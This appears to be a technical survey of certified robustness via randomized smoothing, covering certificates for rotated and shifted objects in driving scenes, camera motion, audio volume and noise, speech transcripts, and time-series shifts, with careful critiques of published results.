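For location, the same argument gives an upper and a lower limit for each of the seven numbers that describe a box (three for its centre, three for its size and one for its direction). Huang and colleagues use these limits to calculate the smallest IoU of any box within them. They enclose every possible position of the box's corners in one shape on the ground, and count any part of that shape outside the true box as lost overlap. This estimate is safe but pessimistic, since no single box could fill the whole shape.

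### Covering the angles in between

Huang and colleagues built the scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed their own vehicle at 15 spots in a town and put another car ahead of it. They varied the car's colour and the presence of buildings and pedestrians, which gave 62 scenes for turning and 62 for shifting. Because the simulator produces a new image and scan for each angle, hidden surfaces can come into view as the car turns.

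The experiments used 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees to cover the 60-degree range and 500 intervals of one centimetre to cover the 5-metre range. The detector runs on 1,000 noisy copies for each interval, so certifying one scene against turning takes 600,000 runs.

The covering gap is harder to bound than it was for stored clouds. When a stored cloud turns by a small angle, its distance from the starting position grows steadily, so the clouds at the two ends of an interval are the furthest apart. Huang and colleagues assume that simulated images and scans also differ most at the ends of an interval, if the interval is small enough, but they say this is hard to prove.

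The assumption could fail if something appears and disappears within one interval. A corner of the car moves about 4 millimetres when the car turns by 0.1 degrees, so a bright edge narrower than that could cross a pixel's line of sight between two tested angles. Huang and colleagues checked the assumption on randomly chosen pairs of images and found no violations. But the check for turning used intervals of up to 0.06 degrees, narrower than the 0.1-degree intervals in the certificates, and it didn't include point clouds.

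The point clouds raise a more serious problem, because the formula for M_p compares two clouds point by point and assumes that both have N points, but a turning car changes the number of returns. Even when the number stays the same, a pulse that just hits the edge of the car at one angle may miss it at the next and return from a wall several metres behind. With 1,000 copies and a 5% risk of error divided among 600 intervals, no certificate is possible once s exceeds about 2.35. If the coordinates are in metres, a single return that moves by 0.6 metres exceeds this limit at the noise width of 0.25 used for turning.

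Such jumps should be common as the car's outline widens, yet some detectors have certificates for every scene. The experiments may therefore have left out the jumps or reduced them by matching the points in some way. If so, the certificates don't fully account for the change of view.

The box certificates also have a smaller statistical problem. The pseudocode divides the 5% risk among the intervals but not among the 14 limits that each box needs, so the true risk could be well above 5%. Correcting this would lower the largest possible s only from 2.35 to 2.26.

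### Fused and single-sensor detectors

The published version, by Huang, Chu and colleagues, covers five detectors, all of which find every car correctly without an attack. The table gives the percentage of scenes certified at the main thresholds.

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, ±20° | Box, ±20° | Detected, ±30° | Box, ±30° | Detected, 10–15 m | Box, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
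| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 69.4 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100 | 0 | 99.7 | 0 | 85.5 | 0 |

The 99.7 for MVX-Net must be a misprint. It doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenes out of 62, and it's higher than the 93.5% of scenes in which the smoothed detector survived an actual attack.

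Huang and colleagues conclude that fused detectors are more robust than single-sensor ones. Fused detectors do have the best certified rates at 30 degrees, but FocalsConv is best for detection and CLOCs for location. CLOCs is the only detector with certificates for both goals over the full ranges. Given its two rates at 30 degrees, the share of scenes where it meets both goals could be anywhere from 3% to 50%. CLOCs also does worse on detection at this range than MonoCon, which uses only a camera.

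The ranking also depends heavily on the thresholds. SECOND has no certified detections at a confidence of 0.8, but at 0.5 it has them in every scene for turns of up to 25 degrees, compared with 67.7% of scenes for CLOCs. SECOND usually finds the car but gives it a lower score. Its 100% location result at 20 degrees is less certain, because an appendix to the 2024 version of *COMMIT* contradicts it, reporting 0% for SECOND on 15 of the same 62 scenes, even at 10 degrees.

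Many of the certified rates of zero for location come from loose bounds. For MVX-Net, Huang and colleagues tried angles 0.01 degrees apart and found no scene in which the smoothed detector's box fell below the threshold, but they couldn't certify any of them. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, no detector has a certificate. The detection bounds are much tighter, and for most detectors the certified rate for turning is within a few percentage points of the rate under attack.

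Smoothing clearly helps at large angles. Under attack at 30 degrees, MVX-Net detects the car in 3.2% of scenes without smoothing and 93.5% with it. But noise can hurt at smaller angles. At 20 degrees, CLOCs detects the car in every scene without smoothing and in half of them with it. Doubling the noise raised CLOCs' certified detection rate at 20 degrees from 50% to 79% but lowered MonoCon's from 76% to 58%. Choosing the noise separately for each detector, or for each sensor as the theorem allows, would probably improve the results.

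### Moving the camera through a known scene

A certificate can avoid the grid if the whole scene is known in three dimensions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, certify image classifiers against camera movement. They built a dataset called MetaRoom from a simulated room with one of 20 objects on a table. A dense point cloud records every surface in the room. To produce an image from a new camera position, a program projects each point onto the picture and keeps the nearest point at each pixel.

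The points move exactly, but the picture doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the next view. Rounding to pixels loses the exact positions, and nearer points hide those behind them. Hu and colleagues therefore go back to the point cloud for every random view. Moving the camera 5 centimetres and then another 3 gives the same view as moving it 8, so the parameters add and the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) applies. The same is true for turns about one axis. (For a combination of the two, the shifts must follow the room's axes, because the camera's own axes turn with it. Equal noise in all three directions would also work.)

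With 1,000 random views per image, Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of test images for movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the object. They certified 88.3% for rolling the camera by up to 7 degrees and 96.7% for turning it left or right by up to 2.5 degrees, the latter with the better of two networks.

These certificates need far fewer runs than COMMIT's, but they are harder to use in a deployed system. To create random views around the camera's current position, the system needs both that position and a map of the room. A robot could avoid needing either by moving its real camera by small random amounts and taking a photograph each time. Hu and colleagues tried smoothing on a robot arm with ten samples per prediction, and it improved accuracy for most movements, though they didn't compute certificates there. A vehicle can't sample another car's turn this way, because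 it can't make that car turn by random angles. COMMIT adds noise directly to the image and scan, so a deployed detector can apply it to any input it receives.

Later work reduces the computation or removes the randomness. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) adds the noise to the pixels to avoid producing so many views. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* replaces sampling with a deterministic proof, on the grounds that even a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in safety-critical uses. So far, deterministic proofs cover much smaller movements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on MetaRoom, with example ranges of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. These are one ten-thousandth of the 10 centimetres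 and 2.5 degrees that Hu and colleagues certified.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) handles larger movements without a map by assuming the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway. A flat surface can't hide parts of itself, so a formula gives the new position of every point in the picture. If the camera only turns in place, the formula works for any scene, because turning doesn't reveal new surfaces. The method still has to estimate pixel values between grid positions, and it bounds these values with connected straight lines before verifying the network.

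For a network that detects runways, Durand and colleagues verified only 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. For traffic signs they verified none at 5 degrees or 1 metre, but 178 of those checks ran out of time, so the result doesn't prove that every sign is vulnerable. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, whose best networks were trained on images from moving cameras, while the runway network had no robustness training.

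### Certificates and real security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but it doesn't show that the model's answer is correct or that the input hasn't been tampered with. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend restricting access to people trusted with the model.

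A stable answer can be wrong, as the results for rotation about a fixed axis showed. Researchers can exclude these wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the true labels, but a car on the road doesn't have those labels.

However, Cullen and colleagues go too far when they argue that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate. Suppose a system receives a point cloud and certifies its answer for turns of up to 20 degrees about a fixed axis. If an attacker can't have turned the object by more than that, the original cloud is inside the certified range and would have received the same answer. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place or whether the answer is right, but it does show that any such attack didn't change the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker stays within the certified range,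 so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can justify such a limit in practice.

COMMIT can't provide this assurance on the road, because computing a certificate requires the image and scan at hundreds of other angles. Its results cover the detectors in 62 simulated scenes per transformation, and a new street or a different model of car would need a new calculation. Certificates for turning and shifting a car also don't cover other attacks, such as the physical ones Huang and colleagues cite that fool cameras and LiDAR at the same time.

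## Audio: volume, added noise and changes of pitch or tempo

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that describe a sound wave at regular intervals, often 16,000 times a second. Changing its volume is the closest audio counterpart to rotating a stored point cloud about a fixed axis. A change of β decibels (dB) multiplies every sample by

10^(β/20),

so +6 dB roughly doubles the samples and −6 dB roughly halves them. A change of α dB followed by one of β dB multiplies them by 10^(α/20) × 10^(β/20), which equals 10^((α+β)/20). Decibels therefore add, as angles do, and a vote over random volumes with standard deviation σ certifies every change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A) dB.

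### Certifying the volume of spoken commands

Fischer, Baader and Vechev tried this in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. They used Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of people saying one of 30 short commands. Their network turned each recording into a compact spectrogram, which shows how the energy at different frequencies changes over time, and classified the spectrogram like an image.

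Audio files usually store each sample as a 16-bit number. A program has to round the samples after changing the volume, so two changes in a row don't exactly match a single combined change. To handle this rounding error, Fischer and colleagues used the same kind of nested vote with coordinate noise as in the earlier gamma-correction example. They drew 150 random volume changes with σ = 3 dB and made 400 noisy copies for each. One certificate took 60,000 network runs and an average of 26.8 seconds.

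The base classifier recognised 93 of the 100 test recordings.

| Certified range | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ±1 dB | 92 |
| ±2 dB | 89 |
| ±3 dB | 83 |
| ±4 dB | 69 |

The paper gives these ranges as ±1.12, ±1.26, ±1.41 and ±1.58 dB, but those numbers are the factors that multiply the samples. A change of 4 dB, for example, multiplies the samples by 1.58, so the certificates are wider than the stated ranges.

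In other ways they are weaker. Fischer and colleagues calculated the rounding error assuming that the attacker changes the volume by at most 3 dB, so their error bound doesn't cover the result for 4 dB. The bound also holds for only about 75% of recordings. If all the exceptions were certified recordings, the 83% at 3 dB would fall to 58%. With a measured rate of 83% on 100 recordings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 90%.

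The drop at 4 dB probably comes from using so few random volumes. The error bound may fail for up to 5% of them, so the method subtracts 0.05 from p_A. After this subtraction, the certified radius is 4.1 dB if all 150 votes agree and 3.8 dB if one differs. With 1,000 random volumes, a recording could still be certified at 4 dB if more than 20 votes differed.

### Rounding, clipping and automatic volume control

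Rounding is a minor problem. Rounding a one-second recording to 16 bits once typically moves it by a total distance of about 0.001, less than the 0.005 that Fischer and colleagues allowed for.

Clipping does more damage than rounding. A 16-bit file can't hold samples beyond ±1, so amplifying a recording too much cuts off its peaks. Suppose a recording peaks at 0.7. Raising it by 6 dB would take the peak to 1.4, but the file stores 1. Lowering it by 6 dB then gives a peak of 0.5. The two changes add up to 0 dB, but every sample whose magnitude was above 0.5 is now at ±0.5. In a pure tone, that is about half of all samples. Lowering the volume first and then raising it causes only rounding errors.

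Clipping breaks the proof only if it happens between the attacker's change and the random one. A smoothed classifier can apply its random volume changes without clipping, because ordinary floating-point numbers can go well above 1. If a program clips the result afterwards, that clipping counts as part of the base classifier, and the theorem holds for any base classifier.

A deployed system also has to bound the error without seeing the original recording. For volume changes of up to about 1 dB, Fischer and colleagues obtained an error bound of at most 0.0055 for 92 of 100 altered recordings. The bound was far larger for the other eight because many of their samples had been clipped at the maximum value, so the original values could have been any amount higher.

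Many audio systems scale each recording to a standard loudness before classifying it. The network then receives the same input at every volume, apart from rounding and clipping, so the system doesn't need to take a vote over random volume changes. Like a rotation-invariant network, it discards information, and can no longer use loudness to tell a nearby sound from a distant one.

### Drawing the factor instead of the decibels

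A program can also draw the multiplying factor directly. Factors multiply instead of adding, they must be positive, and the neutral value is 1. Muravev and Petiushko use a *Rayleigh distribution*, scaled so that half of the random factors are below 1. The chance that a factor is below z is then

1 − 2^(−z²).

An attacker who amplifies the recording by c multiplies every random factor by c. The worst classifier for this attack answers A for all factors up to some limit z_A and another class above it. To match the observed votes, z_A must satisfy 1 − 2^(−z_A²) = p_A. After the attack, this classifier answers A only when the random factor is below z_A/c, which happens more than half the time if z_A/c is above 1. The same argument works in reverse for a quieter recording, so the answer is safe for every factor c with

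√( log₂(1/p_A) ) < c < √( log₂(1/(1 − p_A)) ).

If p_A is 0.9, the certificate holds for any c from 0.39 to 1.82, which is −8.2 to +5.2 dB. Gaussian noise with the same spread in decibels would certify changes of up to 7.1 dB in either direction. The lopsided range may suit audio, since amplification, unlike attenuation, leads to clipping.

The formula has no noise width to adjust, because rescaling a Rayleigh distribution only moves its median. A program could change the width by raising each random factor to a fixed power. A power of one half, for example, would halve, in decibels, the spread of the random volumes and both certified limits.

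Muravev and Petiushko mention volume as an example but tested their method only on images. In their tests of gamma correction, the Rayleigh distribution did best for factors well below 1. Korzh and colleagues also tested only images in *General Lipschitz*. One of their transformations, a contrast change, multiplies every pixel by a factor, just as a volume change multiplies every audio sample. They drew the factor from a log-normal distribution, which is the same as drawing decibels from a Gaussian. They certified 68% of ImageNet photographs for factors from 0.6 to 1.4, which in a recording would be volume changes from −4.4 to +2.9 dB.

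### Noise added to the waveform

Certificates against added noise use coordinate noise on the samples. Their natural scale is the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR),

20 log₁₀( ‖x‖ / ‖δ‖ ),

where x is the recording and δ is what the attacker adds. A higher SNR means quieter noise. According to Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, people find noise hard to hear once the SNR is above 20 to 25 dB.

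In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified networks on Speech Commands and ESC-50. For Speech Commands, they used 12 classes and 5,074 test recordings. For ESC-50, a dataset of five-second environmental sounds, they tested on 400 recordings at a time. They scaled every recording to a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1 and used 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. Certified accuracy here is the share of test recordings classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

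| σ | Median radius | Speech Commands (%) | SNR at that radius | ESC-50 (%) | SNR at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.008 | 92.25 | 84.0 dB | 68.70 | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.016 | 92.55 | 78.0 dB | 68.53 | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 92.65 | 71.9 dB | 68.17 | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.064 | 92.10 | 65.9 dB | 65.53 | 72.9 dB |

Park and colleagues point out that both datasets have the same median radius at each σ, although the SNRs differ. That radius is 3.20σ, the most that 10,000 unanimous votes can certify, so it depends on the number of copies and not on the sounds. The SNRs differ by 7 dB only because one dataset's recordings are five times as long, which makes their norm √5 times as large when the RMS level is fixed at 1.

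All these certificates cover only extremely quiet noise. For a one-second recording with 16,000 samples, the certified SNR is at least 32 dB higher than the SNR of the random noise, whatever σ is. To certify against an attack at an SNR of 25 dB, the random noise would have to be 7 dB louder than the speech. As with point clouds, this is because the certified ball has to cover changes in every direction. At σ = 0.02, the ball covers volume changes of only about 0.004 dB, while randomizing the volume covers several decibels.

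Accuracy on spoken commands barely changed between the lowest and highest σ, so noise with a larger σ would probably extend these certificates. But the 32 dB gap would remain, and it is 39 dB for a five-second recording.

### Waveform or spectrogram?

Park and colleagues mainly argue that a radius means little unless the paper also reports where the noise was added. A typical audio network first converts the waveform to a *log-mel spectrogram* by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows, measuring the energy of each window in several dozen frequency bands, and taking logarithms. Adding the random noise either before or after this conversion gives valid certificates.

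Waveform and spectrogram certificates cover different changes, and no formula converts one radius into the other. Reversing the sign of every sample moves the waveform by twice the waveform's norm but leaves the spectrogram unchanged. In a nearly silent band, a tiny change to the waveform can greatly change the log energy. The ball around a spectrogram also contains many spectrograms that no waveform could produce.

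With σ = 0.02 on ESC-50, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of recordings with noise on the spectrogram and 65.53% with noise on the waveform. On Speech Commands, they certified 91.59% with spectrogram noise and 92.10% with waveform noise. These results don't show that spectrogram smoothing is better for environmental sounds, because the two kinds of noise have different units and the ESC-50 gap is no larger than the reported spread of the waveform result, ±2.95 points. For threats that act on the waveform, such as microphone noise, Park and colleagues recommend certifying the waveform and reporting the signal-to-noise ratio.

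Park and colleagues also tested clipping the waveform to ±1 after adding the noise, in which case the certificate applies to the clipping and the network together. At σ = 0.0025, clipping lowered certified accuracy by about 12 percentage points on Speech Commands, to 80.05%, and by 15 points on ESC-50, to 53.70%. They report that the noisy, clipped waveform differs from the clean one by 272 times the size of the noise on Speech Commands and 231 times on ESC-50.

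The noise contributes little to these factors. A recording with an RMS level of 1 nearly always has many samples beyond ±1, so clipping alters the sound itself. On Speech Commands, the change from clipping is about 68% as large as the whole signal, and it would be nearly the same without noise. If the recordings had been scaled to fit between −1 and 1, clipping after such faint noise would have made almost no difference.

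The paper's factor of 351 for peak normalization is harder to explain. The program restores the original peak after adding noise, according to the printed formula, and this should give a factor close to 1. The figure would fit if the program instead scaled every peak to 1 and typical peaks were about eight times the RMS level. Restoring the original RMS level had practically no effect, as expected.

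*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) certifies models that can listen and talk at the same time. It adds noise to the internal codes that represent the speech, with more noise in some directions than in others. The training method chooses a new noise shape for each short frame of speech, but the shape has to stay fixed for certification, for the same reason that 3DeformRS can't safely choose a new noise level for each object. In some tests, the uneven noise certified up to 10 percentage points more than equal noise in all directions. As with spectrograms, the guarantee covers changes to the codes, not to the sound.

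### Voting on a transcript

Smoothing is harder to apply to speech recognition because the output is a sentence. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so a majority vote could not select one.

They replaced it with ROVER, an older method for combining the outputs of several speech recognisers. ROVER uses the timing of each word to line up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. The table gives word error rates for DeepSpeech2, a standard speech recogniser, on recordings without an attack. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript. Without noise, DeepSpeech2's word error rate was 9.7%.

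| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy transcript | 27 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 100 | 27 | 69 |
| Average of the network's scores over 100 | 25 | 62 |
| ROVER over 16 | 20 | 50 |
| Trained on noise, one transcript | 11 | 16 |
| Trained on noise, ROVER over 16 | 9 | 12 |

Training on noise helps more than voting, and the two work well together. Olivier and Raj attacked 100 recordings to make the recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice. Against the undefended recogniser, the attacks succeeded at an SNR of 27 dB. With noise training and ROVER, they needed much louder noise, at an SNR of 14 dB for σ = 0.01 and 8 dB for σ = 0.02. The attacks took the defence into account, so the results are good evidence of robustness, but not a proof.

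For their proof, Olivier and Raj fix a sentence s and a limit k, and ask whether the transcript of the noisy audio has a word error rate below k relative to s. If the answer is yes with probability at least p, it remains yes more than half the time under every attack δ with ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

This theorem covers single noisy transcripts, not the sentence that ROVER builds from them. To certify the final output, the system could instead return the transcript that needs the fewest word edits to reach more than half of the others. If more than half of the transcripts are within d edits of s, the returned transcript would be at most 3d edits from s, because any two majorities share at least one transcript. This rule resembles the center smoothing that Schuchardt and colleagues used for forces on molecules.

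Computation is a bigger obstacle. Olivier and Raj say that useful certificates would take thousands of runs of a large recogniser, while ROVER becomes impractical beyond about 50 transcripts. The certificates would also cover only very quiet attacks. For a ten-second recording with random noise 12 dB below the speech, even if 1,000 noisy transcripts all passed the test, the certificate would only cover attacks at an SNR of about 56 dB or more, far quieter than those the defence resisted in practice.

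Speaker recognition is closer to ordinary classification. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov et al., 2024) adapts smoothing to this task for attacks of limited Euclidean size. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba et al., 2021) tests smoothing with attacks instead of proofs. When smoothing was combined with a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from a spectrogram, average accuracy under attack was 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended system.

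### Pitch, tempo and reverberation

No published certificate seems to cover the worst case for pitch changes, tempo changes or reverberation in a recording. A volume change is unusual among everyday changes to a sound because it acts on each sample separately without moving it in time.

Playing a recording faster raises its pitch and tempo together. When two speed changes are applied in a row, their factors multiply, so in theory the change is additive in the logarithm of speed. But the samples have fixed positions in time, so changing the speed causes a resampling error, as rotating an image does. Speeding up can also remove high frequencies permanently. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Playing it 25% faster pushes everything above 6,400 hertz past that limit, and slowing it down again doesn't restore those frequencies. If a program instead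 slows a one-second recording to 80% of its speed and keeps only one second of the result, it cuts off the last fifth of the original.

Changing the pitch without the tempo, or the tempo without the pitch, is harder still. A common method cuts the sound into short overlapping frames, moves them closer together or further apart, and adjusts the waves so that neighbouring frames fit. If the method is applied twice, the second pass processes the output of the first, including its small errors, so raising the pitch by one semitone and then by two produces a different waveform from raising it by three at once.

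The alternative for families that aren't composable is to use coordinate noise and test a grid of parameters, but the grid for a waveform would be very large. For a one-second tone of 1,000 hertz, changing the speed by one part in a million moves the waveform by about 0.46. If the random noise is 14 dB quieter than the tone and each test uses 10,000 noisy copies, covering speeds within 10% of the original would require roughly 80,000 tested speeds and 800 million network runs.

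Spectrograms could help here because their windows last around 25 milliseconds, so a slight change of speed may barely affect them. A program could stretch the waveform by each tested amount, add noise to the spectrogram, and bound how much the spectrogram changes between neighbouring tests. The certificate would then cover changes to the sound itself, even though the noise is added to the spectrogram. Someone would still have to prove the bound, which is difficult in quiet bands, where the logarithm is steep.

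Reverberation mixes each sample with delayed copies of earlier ones. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) shows the usual procedure for a robustness test, in which a program combines the recording with the measured echo of a real room, cuts the result to the original length and restores the original energy. In the middle group of rooms, the echo typically took 0.52 seconds to fade by 60 dB. At 16,000 samples a second, describing one such echo takes more than 8,000 numbers. Playing the output in a second room produces the combined echo of both rooms, which usually matches no single room in the collection. Cutting the recording to length also removes the end of the first echo before the second is applied.

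A simpler change in sound colour does fit the additive theorem. Suppose an equalizer takes the frequency spectrum of the whole recording and changes the volume of each band by its own number of decibels. The decibels in each band add, so random settings with the same σ in every band would certify every combination with

√( β₁² + … + β_m² ) < σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where β₁ to β_m are the attacker's changes. This could represent microphones that favour different frequencies, as long as their effect is only on volume. No one seems to have tested it.

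For pitch and tempo, the available guarantees are about random changes instead of the worst one. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, study networks that distinguish real voices from synthetic ones. Their method, PV-VASM, works with any transformation that a program can apply at random:

1. Draw random parameters, transform the recording with each, and note the score Z that the network gives the correct class.
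2. Use Chernoff's inequality, which says that the chance of Z falling below one half is at most the average of exp(tZ − t/2), for any negative t.
3. Estimate that average in several separate batches, take the largest result, and divide it by a number below 1 as a safety margin.

The result is an upper limit on how often a random change causes an error. If the limit is 1% for pitch shifts drawn evenly from two semitones down to two semitones up, there could still be a band of harmful shifts 0.04 semitones wide. An attacker could choose a shift from that band every time, which a certificate for rotation or volume would rule out.

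The limit also depends on an estimate of how much exp(tZ) varies, and rare failures that never appear in the sample could make that estimate too low. A simpler approach, which requires no assumptions about the scores, is to count the errors and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. If 1,000 random changes cause no errors, the true error rate is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. Kushnir and colleagues' method can give smaller limits when the scores are consistently high, and they also apply it to voices from speech generators, where no list of parameters describes all the possible changes.

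## Time series: scaling, shifts and warping

A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the readings of a heart monitor or a temperature sensor. Sound recordings are also time series, but many other series have only a few hundred values. Some changes to a series combine exactly, as rotations about one axis do, while others lose information between the measurements or at the ends of the series.

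### How the changes combine

Scaling every value, as a volume change does to audio, is additive in the logarithm of the factor. Adding a constant to every value is also additive. Scaling and shifting together are composable but not additive, because the order matters. Doubling 4 and then adding 1 gives 9, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 10.

A *circular shift* moves every value along by a whole number of steps, and values that leave at one end re-enter at the other. Applying two circular shifts in a row gives exactly the same result as one shift by the sum of their steps.

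Shifting a series by half a step requires values between the measurements. The simplest estimate is the average of the two neighbours, but this flattens peaks a little each time. The Fourier transform avoids this by writing the series as a sum of waves and shifting each wave separately, so successive fractional shifts add exactly. The table shows both methods applied to a single pulse.

| Operation | Result |
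|---|---|
| Original series | 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 |
| Circular delay of one step | 0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 4 |
| Two half-step delays by averaging | 1, 0, 1, 4, 6, 4 |
| Two half-step delays by Fourier transform | 0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 4 |
| Delay of two steps, then advance of two, in a fixed window | 0, 0, 4, 8, 0, 0 |

The Fourier method fails for one pattern, the wave that alternates between +1 and −1 at every step, because a half-step shift turns it into zeros. The pulse doesn't contain this wave, and neither does any series with an odd number of values. For other series, the base classifier can remove the wave first, which makes the shifts additive again. The shifted series matches a real delay only if the signal repeats after the end of the window and contains no frequencies above half the sampling rate.

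Most signals don't repeat, so a real delay pushes some values out of the window. In the table's last row, the program fills the gaps with zeros, and the second 4 is permanently lost. Two delays in a row still add up to a single delay, but a delay followed by an advance doesn't combine into a single shift. Gaussian noise produces both delays and advances.

*Warping* speeds up some parts of a series and slows down others. Applying two warps in succession gives another warp, but the order matters. Delaying a series by 10 steps and then stretching it to twice its length gives a delay of 20 steps, whereas stretching it first gives a delay of 10. An unrestricted warp can also have nearly as many parameters as the series has values. Some one-parameter families are additive. For example, if time runs from 0 to 1 and each warp replaces t by t^p for some exponent p, the logarithms of the exponents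 add when warps are applied in succession. All of this holds for continuous signals, but warping a stored series can lose information. Skipping the 8 and repeating a 4 turns the stored pulse 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0 into 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, and no later warp can restore the peak.

### Voting over shifts

No published certificate seems to randomize the size of a shift or the shape of a warp. This is surprising for whole-step shifts, because a program can try them all instead of sampling. A series of 300 values has 300 circular shifts, so a vote over all of them takes 300 network runs. The vote is certain to give the same answer for every circularly shifted copy, whereas a guarantee from sampling would hold with 99.9% confidence.

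The same idea works for a window in a longer recording. Suppose a detector votes over 21 windows, from 10 steps before the current one to 10 steps after it. As with uniform noise on an angle, an attacker who delays the whole recording by k steps replaces k of the votes. With 18 votes for class A and 3 for another class, A keeps its majority for any delay or advance of up to 7 steps. The detector has to wait for the later windows, so its answer arrives 10 steps late.

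The orbit-based certificate for rotation-invariant networks also applies to circular shifts, because they preserve Euclidean distances and the distribution of the noise. If the base classifier is invariant to circular shifts, smoothing with coordinate noise certifies every series within σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of any shifted copy of the original. The argument doesn't extend to warps because they can repeat a value, and any error in that value then counts twice in the Euclidean distance.

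### Noise on the measurements

Published methods mostly add coordinate noise, and most of their guarantees hold within a Euclidean distance measured over the whole series. This distance can be large even for a small shift. Moving the pulse by one step changes the series by a distance of 8, which equals the height of the pulse's peak.

In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) try to make the votes more one-sided. They train one network on noisy series with about 10% of the values set to zero at random. To certify a series, they apply five fixed patterns of zeros to each noisy copy, average the network's five outputs, and count the result as one vote. This imitates an ensemble of five networks but takes a fifth of the training time.

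On ChlorineConcentration, a dataset of sensor readings, with σ = 0.4 and a convolutional network, the method raised the average certified radius from 0.24 to about 0.54. Five separately trained networks reached 0.36. Accuracy was around 60% in every case. Attacks of size 0.25 succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 55% with ordinary smoothing and about 25% with the new method. The benefit depends on the data, and on SyntheticControl, at the same σ, the zeros lowered both the average radius and the accuracy of the convolutional network.

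The average radii also need careful reading, because Dong and colleagues must have either left out wrong answers or included their radii, instead of counting them as zero. At σ = 1.6, an ordinary smoothed network on ChlorineConcentration has an average radius of 3.23 and an accuracy of 54.8%. A thousand votes can certify a radius of at most about 2.5σ, or 4.0, so the average could be no higher than about 2.2 if wrong answers counted as zero. All 12 combinations of network and method have an accuracy between 53.7% and 55.1% at this noise level, which suggests that they give nearly every series the same label.

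Forecasting needs a different guarantee because the output is a range of possible futures. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to past measurements and combines the resulting forecasts. It bounds the average gap between matching percentiles of the forecasts before and after an attack. If the smoothed forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a small attack of length δ can change it by at most about sδ/σ. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) applies similar smoothing to forecasts of several series at once.

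Yoon and colleagues also give a guarantee for a "time shift", the closest published result to a shift certificate. It applies when new measurements arrive and the forecaster moves forward by the same number of steps. The old and new forecasts for the same dates can then differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the new measurements and the values the model had predicted. Because the method adds noise to the new measurements and the size of the shift is known, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who shifts the same series by an unknown amount.

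Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, argue that Euclidean distance is the wrong measure and certify summary statistics instead. They report that a network recognising human activities keeps its answer for 28% of test series whenever the mean of each sensor channel changes by no more than 1. Their theorem proves much less, because it compares zero-mean noise to noise with a different mean in each channel, and so only covers adding a constant to a channel. A guarantee for every series with a similar mean would also cover 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 8, which has the same values as the pulse in a different order, and no useful classifier could give the same answer for all such rearrangements.

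The formula for their radius also seems to be wrong, because it uses the covariance of the noise where the standard result uses its inverse. The radius therefore shrinks as the noise grows, although more noise should make a constant offset harder to detect. For independent channels with a variance of 0.1, the radius is ten times too large.

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, use a distance that accounts for time. They treat a heartbeat as material spread along the time axis and measure how much of it must move, and how far, to form another shape. This distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two series' running totals. They adapt an image method that adds random noise to the amounts moved between neighbouring steps. The method gave little protection against attacks beyond a distance of 0.06, and they conclude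 that it has limited success. Delaying a whole heartbeat by one step moves it a distance of 1, so the certificate is far too small to cover even that shift.

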